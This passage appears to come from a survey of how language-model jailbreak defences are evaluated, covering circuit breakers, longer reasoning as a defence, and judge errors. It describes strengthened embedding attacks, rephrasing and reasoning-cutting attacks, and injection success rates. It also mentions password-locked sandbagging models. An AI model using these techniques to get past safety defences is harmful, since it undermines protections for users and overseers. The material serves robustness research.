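The embedding results should have raised suspicion. This attack avoids the problem of discrete text, so it can follow gradients as an image attack does, and nothing limited the size of its changes. Unlimited attacks on image classifiers should succeed every time, yet this one succeeded on only 9.6% of requests to Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noticed the discrepancy and changed three things:

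- The original optimiser was very sensitive to its learning rate. They replaced it with one that uses only the gradient's sign, as PGD does under an L∞ budget.
- The original attack started from a row of filler characters, and models tended to return to the filler after a promising opening. They started from meaningful text.
- They collected 20 responses to each request during the attack, which gave it more chances to succeed.

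| Embedding attack | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 responses | 100 | 100 |

The first two changes added about 42 percentage points on each model without extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune any settings. The last change also gives the automated judge, a language model that decides whether a response is harmful, 20 chances to make a mistake. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response, 20 such responses would produce a false success a third of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of 20 by hand and found one false alarm, on a request for which other responses were harmful, so judge errors probably explain little of the result.

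The stronger attack still followed the models' gradients, so those gradients were informative enough to guide an attack. The first evaluation failed mainly because its search was poor. Poor search is a different problem from gradient masking, but it also makes models look more robust than they are.

Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. The result therefore shows that the original embedding scores were far too optimistic, but not that circuit breakers are useless against weaker attackers. Someone using a closed model through its normal interface can't set embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler regard the attack mostly as a sanity check and a threat to models with public weights. They did not retest GCG or the other text attacks, though they mention that other evaluators were finding working manual jailbreaks.

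Researchers still use circuit breakers, sometimes with narrower claims. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) concerns models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed change to the model's internal activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance without circuit breakers and −11% with them. The paper claims robustness only to the fixed interventions it tested, citing Schwinn and Geisler's result as the reason. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that text attacks adapted to each of 12 recent defences got past most of them over 90% of the time.

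### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning made two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. The models had ordinary safety training but no adversarial training for the tasks in the study. Zaremba and colleagues see this as an advantage, because adversarial training requires developers to anticipate the attacks.

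Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 22.6 at the highest, and between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning made attacks harder but did not prevent them, since the testers still found 20 working prompts at every level.

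Longer reasoning did not always help. An automated attacker that rephrased requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as harmful, since the grader marked some answers as harmful that OpenAI's policies allow. Another attack made the models, especially o1-mini, reason less. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on typical ones, perhaps because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

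#### Replies from other groups

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models by varying the number of reasoning tokens. Increasing reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens raised the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. Most models also got better at not revealing secrets contained in their instructions, but they did not refuse harmful requests more often. The test prompts came from fixed datasets, so the gains may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

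The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They explain that if each token has a chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. When p is 0.01%, that chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The practical harm depends on the attacker's goal, since a model can mention an injected instruction in its reasoning without obeying it.

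*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. Adversarial training is one way to make a model robust. If the hypothesis is right, longer reasoning works better with adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports that most of the nine leading reasoning models tested resisted pressure over several turns of conversation better than ordinary chatbots did, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

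### Which checks carry over

A reasoning model samples each token of its reasoning, and sampling has no derivative. In a white-box test that optimised input embeddings, Zaremba and colleagues worked around this by sampling some reasoning first and treating it as fixed text when computing the gradient. Following this gradient makes that particular reasoning and a wrong answer more likely, but the model may reason differently next time. Longer reasoning can differ in more places, so the falling success rate in this test could partly reflect a weaker attack.

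The unlimited-budget check still works. With no limit on the size of the embeddings, Zaremba and colleagues' attack quickly approached 100% success, unlike the original attack on circuit breakers. This suggests that the attack was basically sound, but it doesn't show that the version restricted to embeddings of normal size was close to the best possible. Zaremba and colleagues say they are less confident about that version.

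Testing an attack on cases with a known solution, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2, doesn't require a gradient either. For a reasoning model, an evaluator could use requests for which human testers have already found a working prompt. If an automated attack fails on most of these requests, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

Gradient-free attacks can beat GCG even on a model with no unusual defence, so a win over GCG is no longer a sign of masking. Failed transfer is also weak evidence. Injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, but a gradient-free attack that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the tasks.

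Evaluators also need to choose attacks by how well they work with the defence in place. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of choosing from the same nine attacks for each harmful behaviour. Choosing the attack strongest on the undefended Gemma 3 model gave a risk score of 0.97 without the defence and 0.57 with it. Choosing the attack strongest against the defence gave 0.91 without it and 0.87 with it, which reduced the defence's apparent benefit from 0.41 to 0.05. Gemma 4 showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference.

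Even a successful attack is harder to verify for language models than for images. An image classifier's measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, but an automated judge's errors can make a language model's measured robustness too high or too low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a new attack with a higher success rate may only be better at exploiting the judge's errors. Rando and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge and gets a near-perfect score because both miss the same harmful responses. Tasks like Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic problems avoid these errors because it is easy to check whether the model answered 42, but they are further from what real attackers want.
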